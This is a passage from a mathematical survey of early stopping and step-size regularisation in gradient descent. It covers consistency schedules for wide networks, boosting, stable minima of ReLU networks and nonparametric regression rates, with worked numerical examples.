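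Suppose the number of updates is fixed and the radius goes to infinity. $B$ stays finite, because gradient descent can move only a limited distance in $t$ updates, but the optimisation error remains. For the coin it is $2/t$, or 0.08 after 25 updates, whatever the width and sample size. A target that needs a reference model of size 40 has an optimisation error of 8 after the same 25 updates. Part of this floor is also real error, since a fixed number of updates leaves the weak directions of a linear model mostly unfitted, as the spectral filter shows.

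The guarantee fails when the radius and the iteration budget grow without limit while the sample size or the width stays fixed. With 10,000 examples and an extremely wide network, the generalisation term is of order 0.1 after 100 updates, 1 after 10,000 updates and 10 after a million. With unlimited data and a fixed width, the linearisation error exceeds its limit of 2, and the theorem no longer gives any bound.

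The stopping radius and the iteration budget can still both go to infinity safely, because $B$ is the smaller of two distances. Only the distance that grows more slowly has to be kept small enough relative to the sample size and the width. If the radius satisfies $\rho R_{\rm gd}=n^{1/4}$, the generalisation term is of order $n^{-1/4}$ even if the number of updates grows as $n^{10}$. If $\rho=m^{-1/8}$ and the width grows faster than $n^{8/3}$, the linearisation error also goes to zero. The radius eventually includes every reference model of finite size, so the theorem implies consistency for this schedule too.

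Without a stopping radius, only the iteration budget limits training, and it must grow more slowly than the sample size. If $t=n/100$, the generalisation term stays at about 0.1, ignoring logarithmic factors, because the number of updates grows in proportion to the data. A smaller fraction lowers this value, but the term still doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. The logarithmic factors make the requirement slightly stricter. When the width is a power of $n$, the full term is of order $\sqrt{t(\ln n)^3/n}$, so even $t=n/\ln n$ is too many updates.

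The bound also limits how fast the width $m$ can grow with the sample size $n$. The generalisation error $\tau_n$ contains the term $(\ln m)^{3/2}/\sqrt n$, which comes from the grid over all inputs. At a fixed sample size, the bound therefore diverges as the width goes to infinity, though extremely slowly. It can go to zero only if $\ln m$ grows more slowly than $n^{1/3}$, which holds when $m$ is any fixed power of $n$.

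### Why noise-free labels relax the constraint

When the Bayes risk is zero, a reference model's risk can be close to zero, so each update adds little to the permitted distance. If some reference model of size 1 classifies every example correctly with a margin of at least $\gamma$, the scaling argument from the previous section gives one of size $\ln(t)/\gamma$ with a risk below $1/t$. Then $t\,R(\overline U)$ is at most 1, and the reference model's size grows only as $\ln t$. For $\gamma=0.1$, going from a thousand to a million updates doubles the size from 69 to 138. On noisy data, the same increase in updates multiplies $\sqrt t$ by 32.

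The theorem's formula for $B$ still contains the term $R\tau_n$ under the square root, to allow for the copy of the reference model doing worse on the sample than on the population. At a fixed sample size, this term eventually makes $B$ grow as $\sqrt t$ again. The term is avoidable here because the lemma behind the theorem uses the copy's empirical risk directly, and that risk is also small if the copy classifies every training example correctly by a wide margin.

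Zero Bayes risk does not guarantee such a margin, because many inputs may lie close to the boundary between the classes even when the labels are free of noise. Suppose the lowest risk of a reference model of size $R$ falls only as $1/R$. The distance bound then grows as $R+\sqrt{t/R}$, up to constants and the factor $1/\rho$. Choosing $R$ of order $t^{1/3}$ minimises the bound, which is then also of order $t^{1/3}$. This growth is slower than $\sqrt t$ but much faster than $\ln t$, so noise-free problems differ in how much coordination they need.

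### A coordinated schedule

Ji and colleagues prove consistency with a schedule that sets no stopping radius and ties everything else to the sample size. It has one free parameter $\xi$ between 0 and 1:

$$t=\frac{n^{1-\xi}}8,\qquad m=n^{\frac{40}3(1-\xi)},\qquad \rho=m^{-1/8},\qquad \eta=\frac4{\rho^2}.$$

The procedure selects the iterate with the lowest empirical risk among the first $t$. As the sample grows, that iterate's population risk converges to the Bayes risk with probability 1, its error rate converges to the lowest possible, and its calibration error goes to zero.

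The proof first fixes a target, such as an excess risk of 0.02. It then chooses a reference model with an excess risk of at most 0.01, which is possible for any distribution on bounded inputs. This model may be very large, but its size does not change with $n$. The remaining errors all go to zero:

- the optimisation and linearisation errors fall as $n^{-(1-\xi)}$
- the sampling error falls as $n^{-5(1-\xi)/3}$
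- the generalisation term falls as $\sqrt{t/n}$, which is of order $n^{-\xi/2}$.

From some sample size onwards, their total is below 0.01. The proof allows the bound to fail with probability of order $1/n^2$ at sample size $n$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 the target is missed at only finitely many sample sizes. The argument works for every target, but the sample size it needs depends on the reference model and hence on the unknown distribution.

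A larger $\xi$ means fewer updates, which lowers the generalisation term but raises the optimisation error. If a reference model of fixed size reaches the Bayes risk, as it does for the coin, both errors are of order $n^{-1/3}$ when $\xi=2/3$. This agrees with the sample size of order $1/\epsilon^3$ found in the previous section.

For a million examples and $\xi=1/2$, the schedule gives $t=1{,}000/8=125$ updates. Without constants and logarithms, the generalisation term is $\sqrt{125/1{,}000{,}000}\approx0.011$. The width is $n^{20/3}=10^{40}$ hidden units, the temperature is $10^{-5}$ and the step size is $4\times10^{10}$. If training continued for $10^8$ updates without a radius, the generalisation term would be 10, which is useless as a bound on the excess risk.

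The table shows how the requirements for the coin problem with a million examples change with the number of updates. The last two columns leave out constants and logarithms, and the last column uses $\rho=m^{-1/8}$.

| Updates | Optimisation error | Generalisation term | Width for a linearisation error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.003 | $2\times10^{21}$ |
| 125 | 0.016 | 0.011 | $1.5\times10^{27}$ |
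| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.1 | $2\times10^{37}$ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 1 | $10^{48}$ |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00000002 | 10 | $5\times10^{58}$ |

The width of $10^{40}$ is larger than the bound requires at 125 updates, because the schedule makes the linearisation error much smaller than the generalisation term. Choosing the width and temperature separately, so that the linearisation and sampling errors are both about 0.011, reduces the width to about $10^{24}$, but a network of that width is still too large for any computer to store.

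The schedule first reaches a full update at 64 examples, where it already requires about $10^{12}$ hidden units. Raising $\xi$ does not solve the problem, because at $\xi=0.9$ a million examples need only $10^8$ units, but the formula gives half an update.

The explicit constants make the guarantee even harder to obtain. With ten input features and a million examples, the constants in the detailed version of the theorem give a linearisation error of about 30,000 on the coin problem, so the condition $\tau_1\le2$ fails. Under the same schedule with $\xi=1/2$, the bound improves on that of a constant score of zero only at around $10^{37}$ examples. The result shows that gradient descent on these networks can be consistent, but it cannot be used in practice to choose a network's width or training time.

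A training schedule can be coordinated even when it uses more updates than examples. Drews and Kohler (2023), in *Analysis of the expected $L_2$ error of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, prove consistency for deep networks trained with squared loss and a step size equal to one divided by the number of updates. Their network is a sum of many small networks. With ten input features, the number of small networks must grow faster than $n^{22}$, and the number of updates faster than $n^{33}$. The schedule is coordinated because the step size shrinks as the number of updates grows, which keeps the total training time near 1.

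### The same requirement in boosting

Matched schedules appeared in boosting theory well before they appeared in neural network theory. Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted sum of simple rules, such as "predict $+1$ if this measurement is above 3". Each round adds the rule and weight that most reduce the average loss on the training sample. Like gradient descent, boosting can eventually fit the noise, so the number of rounds has to grow with the sample size, but not too quickly.

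Zhang and Yu (2005), in *Boosting with early stopping*, measure complexity by the sum of the absolute weights, which plays the same role as distance from initialisation. They prove that boosting is consistent if the number of rounds goes to infinity while this sum stays below a cap $\beta_n$ that grows slowly enough. They also limit the weight each round can add. The permitted growth of the cap is slower than $\sqrt n$ for logistic loss, $n^{1/4}$ for squared loss and $\ln n$ for the exponential loss $e^{-z}$. The exponential loss needs the tightest cap because it becomes extremely steep at large scores of the wrong sign, so a few examples can greatly affect the risk.

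For logistic loss and small enough steps, their bound shows the trade-off directly. If the best combination of rules has weights that sum to $A$, the excess risk is at most of order

$$\frac{\beta_n}{\sqrt n}+\frac{A}{A+\beta_n}+\frac{A+1}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first term corresponds to $\rho B/\sqrt n$ in the network bound. The second measures how far boosting is from the best combination. The cap must grow with $n$ for the second term to vanish, but more slowly than $\sqrt n$ for the first to vanish. A cap of order $\sqrt A\,n^{1/4}$ balances them. For $A=4$ and a million examples, this cap is about 63, and both terms are about 0.06.

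Zhang and Yu also ran a simulation with 100 training examples, in which the best possible error rate was 25%. The fitted function had roughly the right shape after 32 rounds but looked random after 1,024. Their theory suggests that larger samples permit later stopping and make the exact stopping point less important. They note that this may be why boosting often seems hard to overfit in practice.

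AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, uses exponential loss and does not limit the weight added in each round. *AdaBoost is Consistent* (Bartlett and Traskin, 2007) proves that its error rate approaches the lowest possible if it stops after $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ rounds, for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the simple rules AdaBoost combines come from a class of limited complexity, and that combinations of them can approach the lowest possible exponential risk. Here $\varepsilon$ has the same role as $\xi$ in the network schedule.

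Their generalisation term also contains the factor $\sqrt{t/n}$, but for a different reason. After $t$ rounds, the classifier combines at most $t$ rules, and the complexity of these combinations grows roughly in proportion to $t$. The rules' weights may be very large, so Bartlett and Traskin cut off all scores beyond $\kappa\ln n$ in the analysis, where $\kappa$ is a small positive constant. At that limit the slope of the exponential loss is $n^\kappa$, so the term is of order $n^\kappa\sqrt{t/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. With $t=n^{1-\varepsilon}$, the term goes to zero only if $\kappa$ is less than $\varepsilon/2$. Cutting off the scores leaves the predicted labels unchanged, so their result covers error rates, but it does not cover predicted probabilities, as a bound on a network's logistic risk would.

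The optimisation part of their proof is much weaker than the corresponding part of the proof for networks. Its error term falls only as $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$, which limits the guaranteed rate for the classification error to $(\ln n)^{-1/4}$, even if the approximation error falls quickly. At a million examples, that factor is still 0.52. In boosting, as in neural networks, a proof that the risk eventually reaches the optimum can guarantee little at realistic sample sizes.

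### A diverging bound is not a diverging risk

For AdaBoost, the point where the consistency proof stops applying is far from the point where the method is known to fail. With $n$ training examples, the proof covers fewer than $n$ rounds. When AdaBoost combines linear classifiers, an earlier result guarantees that it fits every training label after $8n^2\ln n$ rounds, and Bartlett and Traskin conclude that it is not consistent if run that long. For a million examples, the proof covers fewer than $10^6$ rounds, while a perfect fit is guaranteed only after about $10^{14}$. Bartlett and Traskin say they do not know what happens in between.

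When an upper bound goes to infinity, the argument behind it no longer limits the risk, but the actual risk may rise, stay the same or fall. The logistic risk can diverge because scores can become arbitrarily large with the wrong sign, while the error rate never exceeds 1.

Ji and colleagues call part of the blow-up "purely technical" because their analysis breaks down far from initialisation. That description best fits the linearisation error, which measures how poorly a linear model with fixed features describes the network. A network that such a model describes poorly may predict better or worse. The network's predictions need not change when $\tau_1$ passes 2.

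The generalisation term, which is more relevant to overfitting, depends on how well the linearised networks within distance $B$ could match random labels. Matching them with scores of size 1 requires $\rho B$ to be at least about $\sqrt n$. When $t$ is much smaller than $n$, the distance bound keeps $\rho B$ well below this threshold, up to constants. Once $t$ is comparable to $n$, the proof can no longer rule out that gradient descent has fitted noise, but it does not show that this has happened or that fitting the noise would worsen predictions on other inputs.

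For very long training at a fixed sample size, the $\sqrt t$ growth overestimates the distance. The regret inequality allows any comparison weights, including weights that interpolate the training sample. In a network wide enough to have such weights in the region where the linearisation is accurate, some weights at a distance of order $\ln t$ have an empirical risk below $1/t$. Comparing gradient descent with them limits its distance to order $\ln t$ as well. So the term of 10 in the example above reflects the choice of comparison weights more than where the trained weights would be after $10^8$ updates. The generalisation bound still fails, because interpolating random labels already takes a $\rho B$ of order $\sqrt n$ or more.

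Wu and colleagues prove that in noisy logistic regression with at least as many dimensions as examples, gradient descent run to convergence has infinite logistic risk, because its weights grow without limit while it still misclassifies some new cases. By contrast, *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) hypothesises, based on experiments, that large, deep image classifiers with competitive accuracy do not benefit from early stopping even when many labels are random.

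## Does the step size matter apart from the total training time?

When the steps are small, the step size $\eta$ and the number of updates $t$ affect the outcome of gradient descent almost only through their product, the training time. Large steps also regularise in a way that does not depend on when training stops.

When steps are small, the spectral filter depends almost entirely on the total training time, which is the step size times the number of updates. In a direction with eigenvalue 0.1, 20 updates at a step size of 0.5 leave a fraction $(1-0.05)^{20}=0.358$ of the least-squares fit still to be learned. With 200 updates at a step size of 0.05, the fraction is 0.367. Gradient flow, run for the same training time of 10, leaves $e^{-1}=0.368$.

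Gradient flow follows the differential equation $dW/ds=-\nabla\widehat R(W)$, and gradient descent is the simplest numerical method for solving it, the Euler method. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) cites the classical result that, under mild smoothness conditions, the gap between the two is of order $\eta$. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) gives an explicit bound for linear classifiers. Up to a training time $T$, the weights differ by at most

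$$\tfrac12 L\eta T\qquad\text{for }\eta\le 1/L,$$

where $L$ is the smoothness constant and the gradient has length at most 1. During each update, gradient descent keeps using the gradient from the start of the step, while the gradient along the flow changes. This causes an error of at most $L\eta^2/2$ per update. Convexity prevents earlier errors from growing, so $T/\eta$ updates add up to the stated bound. For two classes and inputs of length at most 1, $L$ is 1/4. At a training time of 100, the bound is then 1.25 for a step size of 0.1 and 0.125 for a step size of 0.01.

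The risk of a neural network is not convex, so early errors can grow. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, compared gradient descent directly with gradient flow, which they followed using a more accurate numerical method. They tracked the curvature of the empirical risk, its largest second derivative in any direction. For many of their networks, though not all, gradient descent stayed close to gradient flow until the curvature reached $2/\eta$, and then left it. If the curvature along the flow never gets that high, only the training time matters.

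### Joint limits of step size and iteration budget

The effect of shrinking the step size depends on how the number of updates changes with it. The table gives the unfitted fraction at eigenvalue 0.1 for three rules for setting the number of updates, which agree at a step size of 0.5.

| Step size | 20 updates | $10/\eta$ updates | $5/\eta^2$ updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.358 |
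| 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.367 | 0.00004 |
| 0.005 | 0.990 | 0.368 | below $10^{-43}$ |

With a fixed number of updates, the trained model approaches its initialisation as the step size $\eta$ goes to zero. If the number of updates grows as $1/\eta$, the training time stays at 10 and the regularisation stays close to that of ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1. If the number of updates grows faster than $1/\eta$, the training time goes to infinity and the regularisation disappears.

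When the sample also grows, the training time has to grow at the right rate. The rule of Yao and colleagues for $r=1$ requires a training time of order $n^{1/4}$. With a step size of $n^{-1/2}$, that takes $n^{3/4}$ updates. With only $n^{1/4}$ updates at that step size, the training time would be $n^{-1/4}$, and the model would learn less and less as the data grew.

### Why the network theorem's step size can grow with width

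In the consistency theorem of Ji and colleagues, the step size $\eta=4/\rho^2$ grows with the width. With $\rho=m^{-1/8}$, it is 40 for $10^4$ hidden units and 400 for $10^8$. However, as explained earlier, an update changes any score by at most $\eta\rho^2$, which is 4 at every width. If we measured the weights in units of $1/\rho$, the step size would be 4 for every network.

The lemma behind the theorem also covers smaller steps. It requires $t\ge1/(2\eta\rho^2\epsilon_{\rm gd})$ updates, and the distance it allows grows with $\sqrt{\eta t}$, so a tenth of the step size with ten times the updates gives the same guarantee. For a million examples and $\xi=1/2$, the consistency schedule uses 125 updates at a step size of $4\times10^{10}$. A step size of 1 would need five trillion updates. After only 125 updates at that step size, no score could change by more than about $10^{-8}$, so the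 network would remain effectively untrained.

### Where gradient descent can settle

A large step size limits which minima gradient descent can reach. Near a minimum $w^*$, the risk along one direction is approximately $\frac h2(w-w^*)^2$ plus a constant, where $h$ is the curvature. The slope is $h(w-w^*)$, so one update gives

$$w_{s+1}-w^*=(1-\eta h)(w_s-w^*).$$

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if $1-\eta h$ lies between $-1$ and 1, which means $h<2/\eta$. For a step size of 0.5, the curvature limit is 4. At a curvature of 3, each update overshoots the minimum but halves the distance. At a curvature of 5, each update multiplies the distance by 1.5, so a distance of 0.01 grows to 0.58 in ten updates, and more training does not help. With many weights, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the matrix of second derivatives, so the largest eigenvalue determines whether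 the distance grows along any of them. A minimum is called stable if this eigenvalue is at most $2/\eta$.

In linear regression, the curvature is the same everywhere, so the limit only determines whether gradient descent converges. In a network, different minima can have different curvatures. For the model $uvx$ from earlier, with inputs of average square 1 and a least-squares value of 1, the empirical risk is $\frac12(uv-1)^2$ plus a constant. Every pair with $uv=1$ is a minimum, and its largest curvature is $u^2+v^2$. This is 2 at $u=v=1$ but about 16 at $u=4$, $v=1/4$. With a step size of 0.5, gradient descent can settle at the first pair but not the second.

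The step size also has a weaker effect below this limit. Gradient flow keeps $u^2-v^2$ constant, while each gradient descent update multiplies it by $1-\eta^2(uv-1)^2$. A fixed training time $T$ takes $T/\eta$ updates, so the total change is of order $\eta$. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (2025) proves that, for two-layer linear networks, gradient descent ends at flatter solutions with smaller weights than gradient flow, and that the difference grows with the step size.

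None of this plays a role in the theorem of Ji and colleagues. Because they train only the hidden weights, the score is linear in the weights except where a unit switches. The curvature of the risk, wherever it exists, is at most $\rho^2/4$, which is below the limit $2/\eta = \rho^2/2$. Every minimum is therefore stable, and the regularisation comes only from the training time and the stopping radius.

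### Stable minima with one input

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* that the curvature limit can prevent overfitting without early stopping. Their network has one input and one hidden layer, and gradient descent trains both layers and the biases on squared loss. The fitted function $f$ is made of straight pieces that meet at knots, where a unit switches on or off. A unit with input weight $u$ and output weight $v$ changes the slope by $|uv|$ at its knot. As in the example above, the curvature grows with $u^2+v^2$, which is at least $2|uv|$, so a flat minimum cannot have many large changes of slope.

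For inputs between $-x_{\max}$ and $x_{\max}$, with $x_{\max}\ge1$, their theorem states that at any weights with curvature at most $2/\eta$,

$$\int|f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx\;\le\;\frac1\eta-\frac12+x_{\max}\sqrt{2\widehat R(f)} .$$

The risk must be twice differentiable at those weights. $\widehat R$ is half the mean squared training error. The integral sums the absolute changes in slope at the knots, each multiplied by a factor $g$ that depends on the inputs. The number of hidden units does not appear.

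To prove this, Qiao and colleagues split the matrix of second derivatives into two parts. The first comes from the gradients of the network's output, and its largest eigenvalue is at least 1 plus twice the integral. Adding the second, which comes from the training errors, lowers the largest eigenvalue by at most $2x_{\max}\sqrt{2\widehat R}$. The bound follows because the largest eigenvalue of the full matrix is at most $2/\eta$.

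The weight $g$ is small near the edges of the data. For inputs spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, $g$ is 0.14 at the centre and 0.00017 at 0.9. A unit that is active only beyond 0.9 affects a twentieth of the examples, so it adds little curvature even when its weights are large. Under the theorem, a bend at 0.9 can therefore be about 800 times sharper than one at the centre.

Unless the step size is very small, a function that interpolates noisy labels must bend more than the theorem allows. Suppose the true function is zero, the inputs are evenly spaced and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. Neighbouring labels differ by about $\sigma$ over a gap of order $1/n$, so an interpolating function has slopes of order $\sigma n$. The slope changes at about $n$ points, so the total change in slope is of order $\sigma n^2$. Qiao and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no interpolating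 function is stable unless the step size is of order $1/n^2$ or smaller, so ten times as much data lowers this threshold by a factor of 100.

They also bound the squared error relative to the true function, by order $n^{-4/5}$ up to logarithms. The bound applies on an interval inside the range of the data, such as the middle two thirds for evenly distributed inputs, and it assumes that

- the training error on the interval is no higher than that of the true function
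- the weights stay below a fixed limit
- the total change of slope in the true function is within what the step size allows.

The rate $n^{-4/5}$ is the best possible for functions with a bounded total change of slope. Methods whose predictions are linear in the labels, such as kernel regression by gradient descent with a preset stopping time, have a slower best rate on the hardest of these functions. Qiao and colleagues give it as $n^{-2/3}$, but the classical result is $n^{-3/4}$. At 10,000 examples, $n^{-3/4}$ is about 1.6 times as large as $n^{-4/5}$, before constants. The regularisation from large steps can therefore achieve a faster rate on these functions than early stopping near the initial weights can. However, the theorem describes minima where gradient descent could settle and does not prove that it reaches one with a low enough training error.

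Qiao and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on 30 noisy observations of a tent-shaped function. A step size of 0.4 gave a simple function with few knots, while 0.01 gave one that followed the noise. The error was lowest at intermediate step sizes. The hidden units ended far from their initial state, so the linearisation does not explain these results.

### The curvature limit disappears as the steps shrink

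In the bound above, $1/\eta-1/2$ is 2 for a step size of 0.4 and 99.5 for 0.01, and it goes to infinity as the step size goes to zero. The bound on squared error contains the factor $\eta^{-2/5}$, so a step size 100 times smaller makes it about 6 times larger. Changing the stopping time does not affect this, because the limit $2/\eta$ does not depend on $t$.

As the step size $\eta$ shrinks towards zero, the curvature limit vanishes. Early stopping keeps its effect if the number of updates $t$ grows as $1/\eta$, but loses it if $t$ grows faster. With a constant step size and unlimited updates, early stopping has no effect, but the curvature limit remains. Shrinking the step size to match gradient flow therefore gives up a form of regularisation that does not depend on a well-chosen stopping time. The fitted function may still be simple, since a short enough training time keeps it close to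 its initialisation.

### More than one input

The guarantee becomes much weaker as the input dimension grows. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) considers inputs spread evenly over a ball in $d$ dimensions. It bounds the gap between training and test error for all stable networks by order $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$, and proves that no analysis can improve this rate beyond $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. For $d=10$, halving the error takes about 4 million times as much data at the first rate and 45 times at the second. Networks with small weights, such as those trained with weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights), have a rate of about $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

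The guarantee is again weakest at the edge of the data. In one dimension, 10% of the ball lies within a tenth of its radius from the surface, but in ten dimensions 65% does. A hidden unit also has many more directions in which it can cut off a few points near the surface. Such a unit can have large weights and fit the noise in those points without adding much curvature, which Liang and colleagues call neural shattering. Even for $d=1$, including the edges slows the guaranteed rate for the squared error from $n^{-4/5}$ to $n^{-4/11}$, and they prove that the rate cannot be better than $n^{-1/2}$.

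They observed the effect in a network with 2,048 hidden units, trained on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. At a step size of 0.9, the curvature hovered around the limit of 2.2, and each unit was active on at most 10% of the examples. The squared error was about 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1, so the network had fitted the noise. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, the error was 0.055.

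The arrangement of the inputs matters, not only their number. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues prove in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) that if the data lie on a fixed number of $m$-dimensional balls, the rate is $n^{-1/(2m+4)}$, regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space. At the opposite extreme, when the data lie on the surface of a sphere, a plane can separate any example from all the others, so a network can use one hidden unit per example. For labels of size at most $D$, such a network interpolates the data with a curvature of at most $1+(D^2+2)/n$. With $D=3$ and 1,000 examples, this bound is 1.011, so the solution is stable for any step size up to about 1.98.

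Their experiments with 50 inputs agree with this. With a noise variance of 1, networks trained on data from a sphere had a squared error of 1.02 relative to the true function, compared with 0.07 for networks trained on data from 20 lines. The network also resisted overfitting MNIST images for tens of thousands of updates, but it quickly interpolated the same number of Gaussian inputs. Real data may therefore be closer to the favourable case than the rates for a full ball suggest.

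Low curvature is not a reliable sign of good predictions. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found in large-scale experiments that regularised models, including those trained with weight decay or data augmentation, often ended at sharper minima, which could coincide with better accuracy on new data and better calibration.

### Logistic loss

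The results on squared loss do not carry over to logistic loss, because its curvature falls towards zero as predictions become more confident. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, prove that for any labels on $n$ evenly spaced inputs, some network gives every training example a score of size $\gamma$ with the right sign and has a curvature of at most order

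$$(n^2\gamma+1)\,e^{-\gamma}.$$

For $n=100$ and $\gamma=20$, this is 0.0004, ignoring constants. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 excludes only curvatures above 2, so it can't rule out this network, even if every label is random.

*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) points out that the risk of a network that separates its training data also has no minimum at finite weights. The risk approaches zero only as the weights go to infinity. In linear logistic regression on separable data, gradient descent converges at any constant step size. *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (2026) describes earlier results in which large steps speed up this convergence, so a larger step size brings interpolation sooner instead of preventing it.

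Qiao and Wang produced such a case with ten examples, pure-noise labels and 20 hidden units. After 100,000 updates at a step size of 1, the network was close to interpolating and the curvature was falling to zero. But with larger samples of 80 to 400 examples, 400 hidden units and a random start, large steps led to simple functions that did not interpolate, while small steps led to overfitting. At a fixed step size, the excess risk fell quickly as the sample grew.

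Qiao and Wang's positive theorem assumes that the excess risk already goes to zero, however slowly. For stable networks with bounded scores and a training loss no higher than that of the true function, the excess risk is then of order $n^{-2/5}$ within the range of inputs where the true probabilities are not too close to 0 or 1. They call this rate near-optimal, but with bounded scores the excess logistic risk is within constant factors of squared error, so $n^{-4/5}$ should be possible. For logistic loss, then, the curvature limit can improve the rate of a method that is already consistent, but it cannot replace early stopping in the proof of consistency.

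## Which other networks and losses have such guarantees?

Researchers have proved similar guarantees for regression with squared loss, deep networks, and training examples that depend on one another. In nearly all of these proofs, the hidden weights stay close to their random initial values, as in the logistic-loss theorem of Ji and colleagues. The proofs differ mostly in what they assume about the target function and how wide the network must be.

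### Regression with two layers

In regression, the label is a number. Under squared loss, the best prediction at an input $x$ is the average label there, $f^*(x)$, and a network's excess risk is its mean squared distance from $f^*$.

Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2021), in *Nonparametric Regression with Shallow Overparameterized Neural Networks Trained by GD*, train the hidden layer of a two-layer network with smooth units on inputs of length 1. If the labels are noiseless, $f^*$ only has to be Lipschitz. With a constant step size and about $n^4$ hidden units, the excess risk falls to order $n^{-2/(d+2)}$ after about $n\ln n$ updates. This bound continues to hold however long training continues.

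The proof resembles the analysis of the nearest-neighbour rule. It splits the error at a new input into three parts, using the closest training input as an intermediate point:

- the change in $f^*$ between the two inputs
- the network's error at the training input
- the change in the network's prediction between the two inputs.

The first part shrinks because the closest training input gets closer as the sample grows. Gradient descent removes the second by fitting the labels. Bounding the third requires the trained network to be Lipschitz, which depends on the size of its weights. In a wide enough network, the weights follow the linearisation's weights, and the length of those is bounded regardless of training time.

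Kuzborskij and Szepesvári call this rate optimal relative to a benchmark for noisy labels. Without noise, copying the label of the nearest training point does better. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in ten dimensions, this method's error falls as $n^{-0.22}$, compared with $n^{-0.17}$ for the network's bound.

With noisy labels, fitting the training inputs exactly would reproduce the noise, so the proof limits the second part by stopping early. It borrows the rule of Yao and colleagues for kernel regression, which is $n^{1/(2r+2)}$ updates, here at a step size of 1. The index $r$ must exceed one half, so training never lasts longer than about $n^{1/3}$ updates. The excess risk is then of order

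$$n^{-2/(d+2)}+n^{-(2r-1)/(2r+2)} .$$

For $r=1$ and ten features, the two terms are $n^{-1/6}$ and $n^{-1/4}$.

The noisy theorem also makes the stronger assumption that the target $f^*$ belongs to the NTK's function space, so an infinitely wide linearised network can represent it with weights at a finite distance from their initial values. For ten features, a known sufficient condition is that $f^*$ is even and has five bounded derivatives. The theorem therefore covers functions much smoother than Lipschitz ones, but its first term still shrinks at the slow Lipschitz rate.

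Yang and Li (2024), in *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression*, reach the faster rate of kernel regression for targets in this space. They train the hidden layer of a ReLU network whose units start in pairs that cancel, so the untrained network outputs exactly zero. The rate is $\varepsilon_n^2$, where $\varepsilon_n$ solves

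$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_j\min\left\{1,\frac{\lambda_j}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}=\varepsilon^2 .$$

Here $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the NTK and $\sigma$ measures the noise. Each direction with an eigenvalue above $\varepsilon^2$ counts once in the sum, and weaker directions count as a fraction. The sum is roughly the effective number of parameters after a training time of $1/\varepsilon^2$. The left-hand side is therefore the variance at that time, and the right-hand side is the order of the squared bias. Stopping after about $1/\varepsilon_n^2$ updates at a constant step size balances the two.

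If $\lambda_j$ falls as $j^{-(d+1)/d}$, as it does for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the stopping time grows as $n^{(d+1)/(2d+1)}$ and the error falls as $n^{-(d+1)/(2d+1)}$. With ten features and 10,000 examples, that is about 125 updates and an error of order 0.008. The required width is $d^{5/2}/\varepsilon_n^{25}$, which in this example is about $10^{26}$ units before multiplying by $d^{5/2}$ and constants.

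Yang and Li say the result needs no assumptions about the distribution of bounded inputs. The input distribution affects the eigenvalues and hence the rate, but the eigenvalues of a bounded kernel have a bounded sum, so the equation above always gives an $\varepsilon_n^2$ of order $n^{-1/2}$ or smaller, in any dimension. High dimensions still make the guarantee more restrictive, because fewer functions belong to the NTK's space.

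The formal setup also requires the inputs to have a density. This excludes inputs on the surface of a sphere, which are among Yang and Li's examples. The assumption ensures that no two training inputs are identical, which may be all the proof needs.

They also object that Kuzborskij and Szepesvári's bound contains the noise variance and so can't be optimal. But that variance is the Bayes risk, which Kuzborskij and Szepesvári include in their definition of risk. The bound is suboptimal for this function space because of the $n^{-2/(d+2)}$ term.

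### Flipped labels

*Gradient descent with early stopping is provably robust to label noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2020) proves an earlier result for clustered data with some wrong labels. Stopping early helps there because of the spectral filter.

Suppose 1,000 training examples form ten equal clusters. Each cluster has one correct label, $+1$ or $-1$, but 20% of its labels are flipped. Let the kernel be 1 between an example and itself, 0.99 between two examples in the same cluster and 0 between clusters. The kernel matrix divided by $n$ then has ten eigenvalues of about 0.1, one for the average label of each cluster. The other 990 eigenvalues, for differences between examples in the same cluster, are 0.00001.

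By training time 50, gradient flow has fitted 99% of the cluster averages but only 0.05% of the differences. Scores are close to 0.6 in clusters whose correct label is $+1$ and close to $-0.6$ in the others, so the model predicts the correct label even for examples with flipped labels. It starts to reproduce the flipped labels only at a training time of about 47,000.

The two stages also require the weights to move very different distances. In the linearised model, the shortest change in the weights that fits the cluster averages has length 1.9. Fitting every label exactly requires a change of length about 250, because examples in the same cluster have almost identical features and the weights must amplify the small differences between them. A limit on distance from initialisation can therefore separate the correct labels from the flipped ones.

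This mechanism works only if most labels in every cluster are correct. If most labels in one cluster are wrong, gradient descent learns the wrong label there first, and a network stopped early will still predict it.

### Deep networks

Kohler and several co-authors have proved consistency and convergence rates for a special type of deep network. It adds up $K$ small networks that run in parallel:

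$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k\,g_k(x).$$

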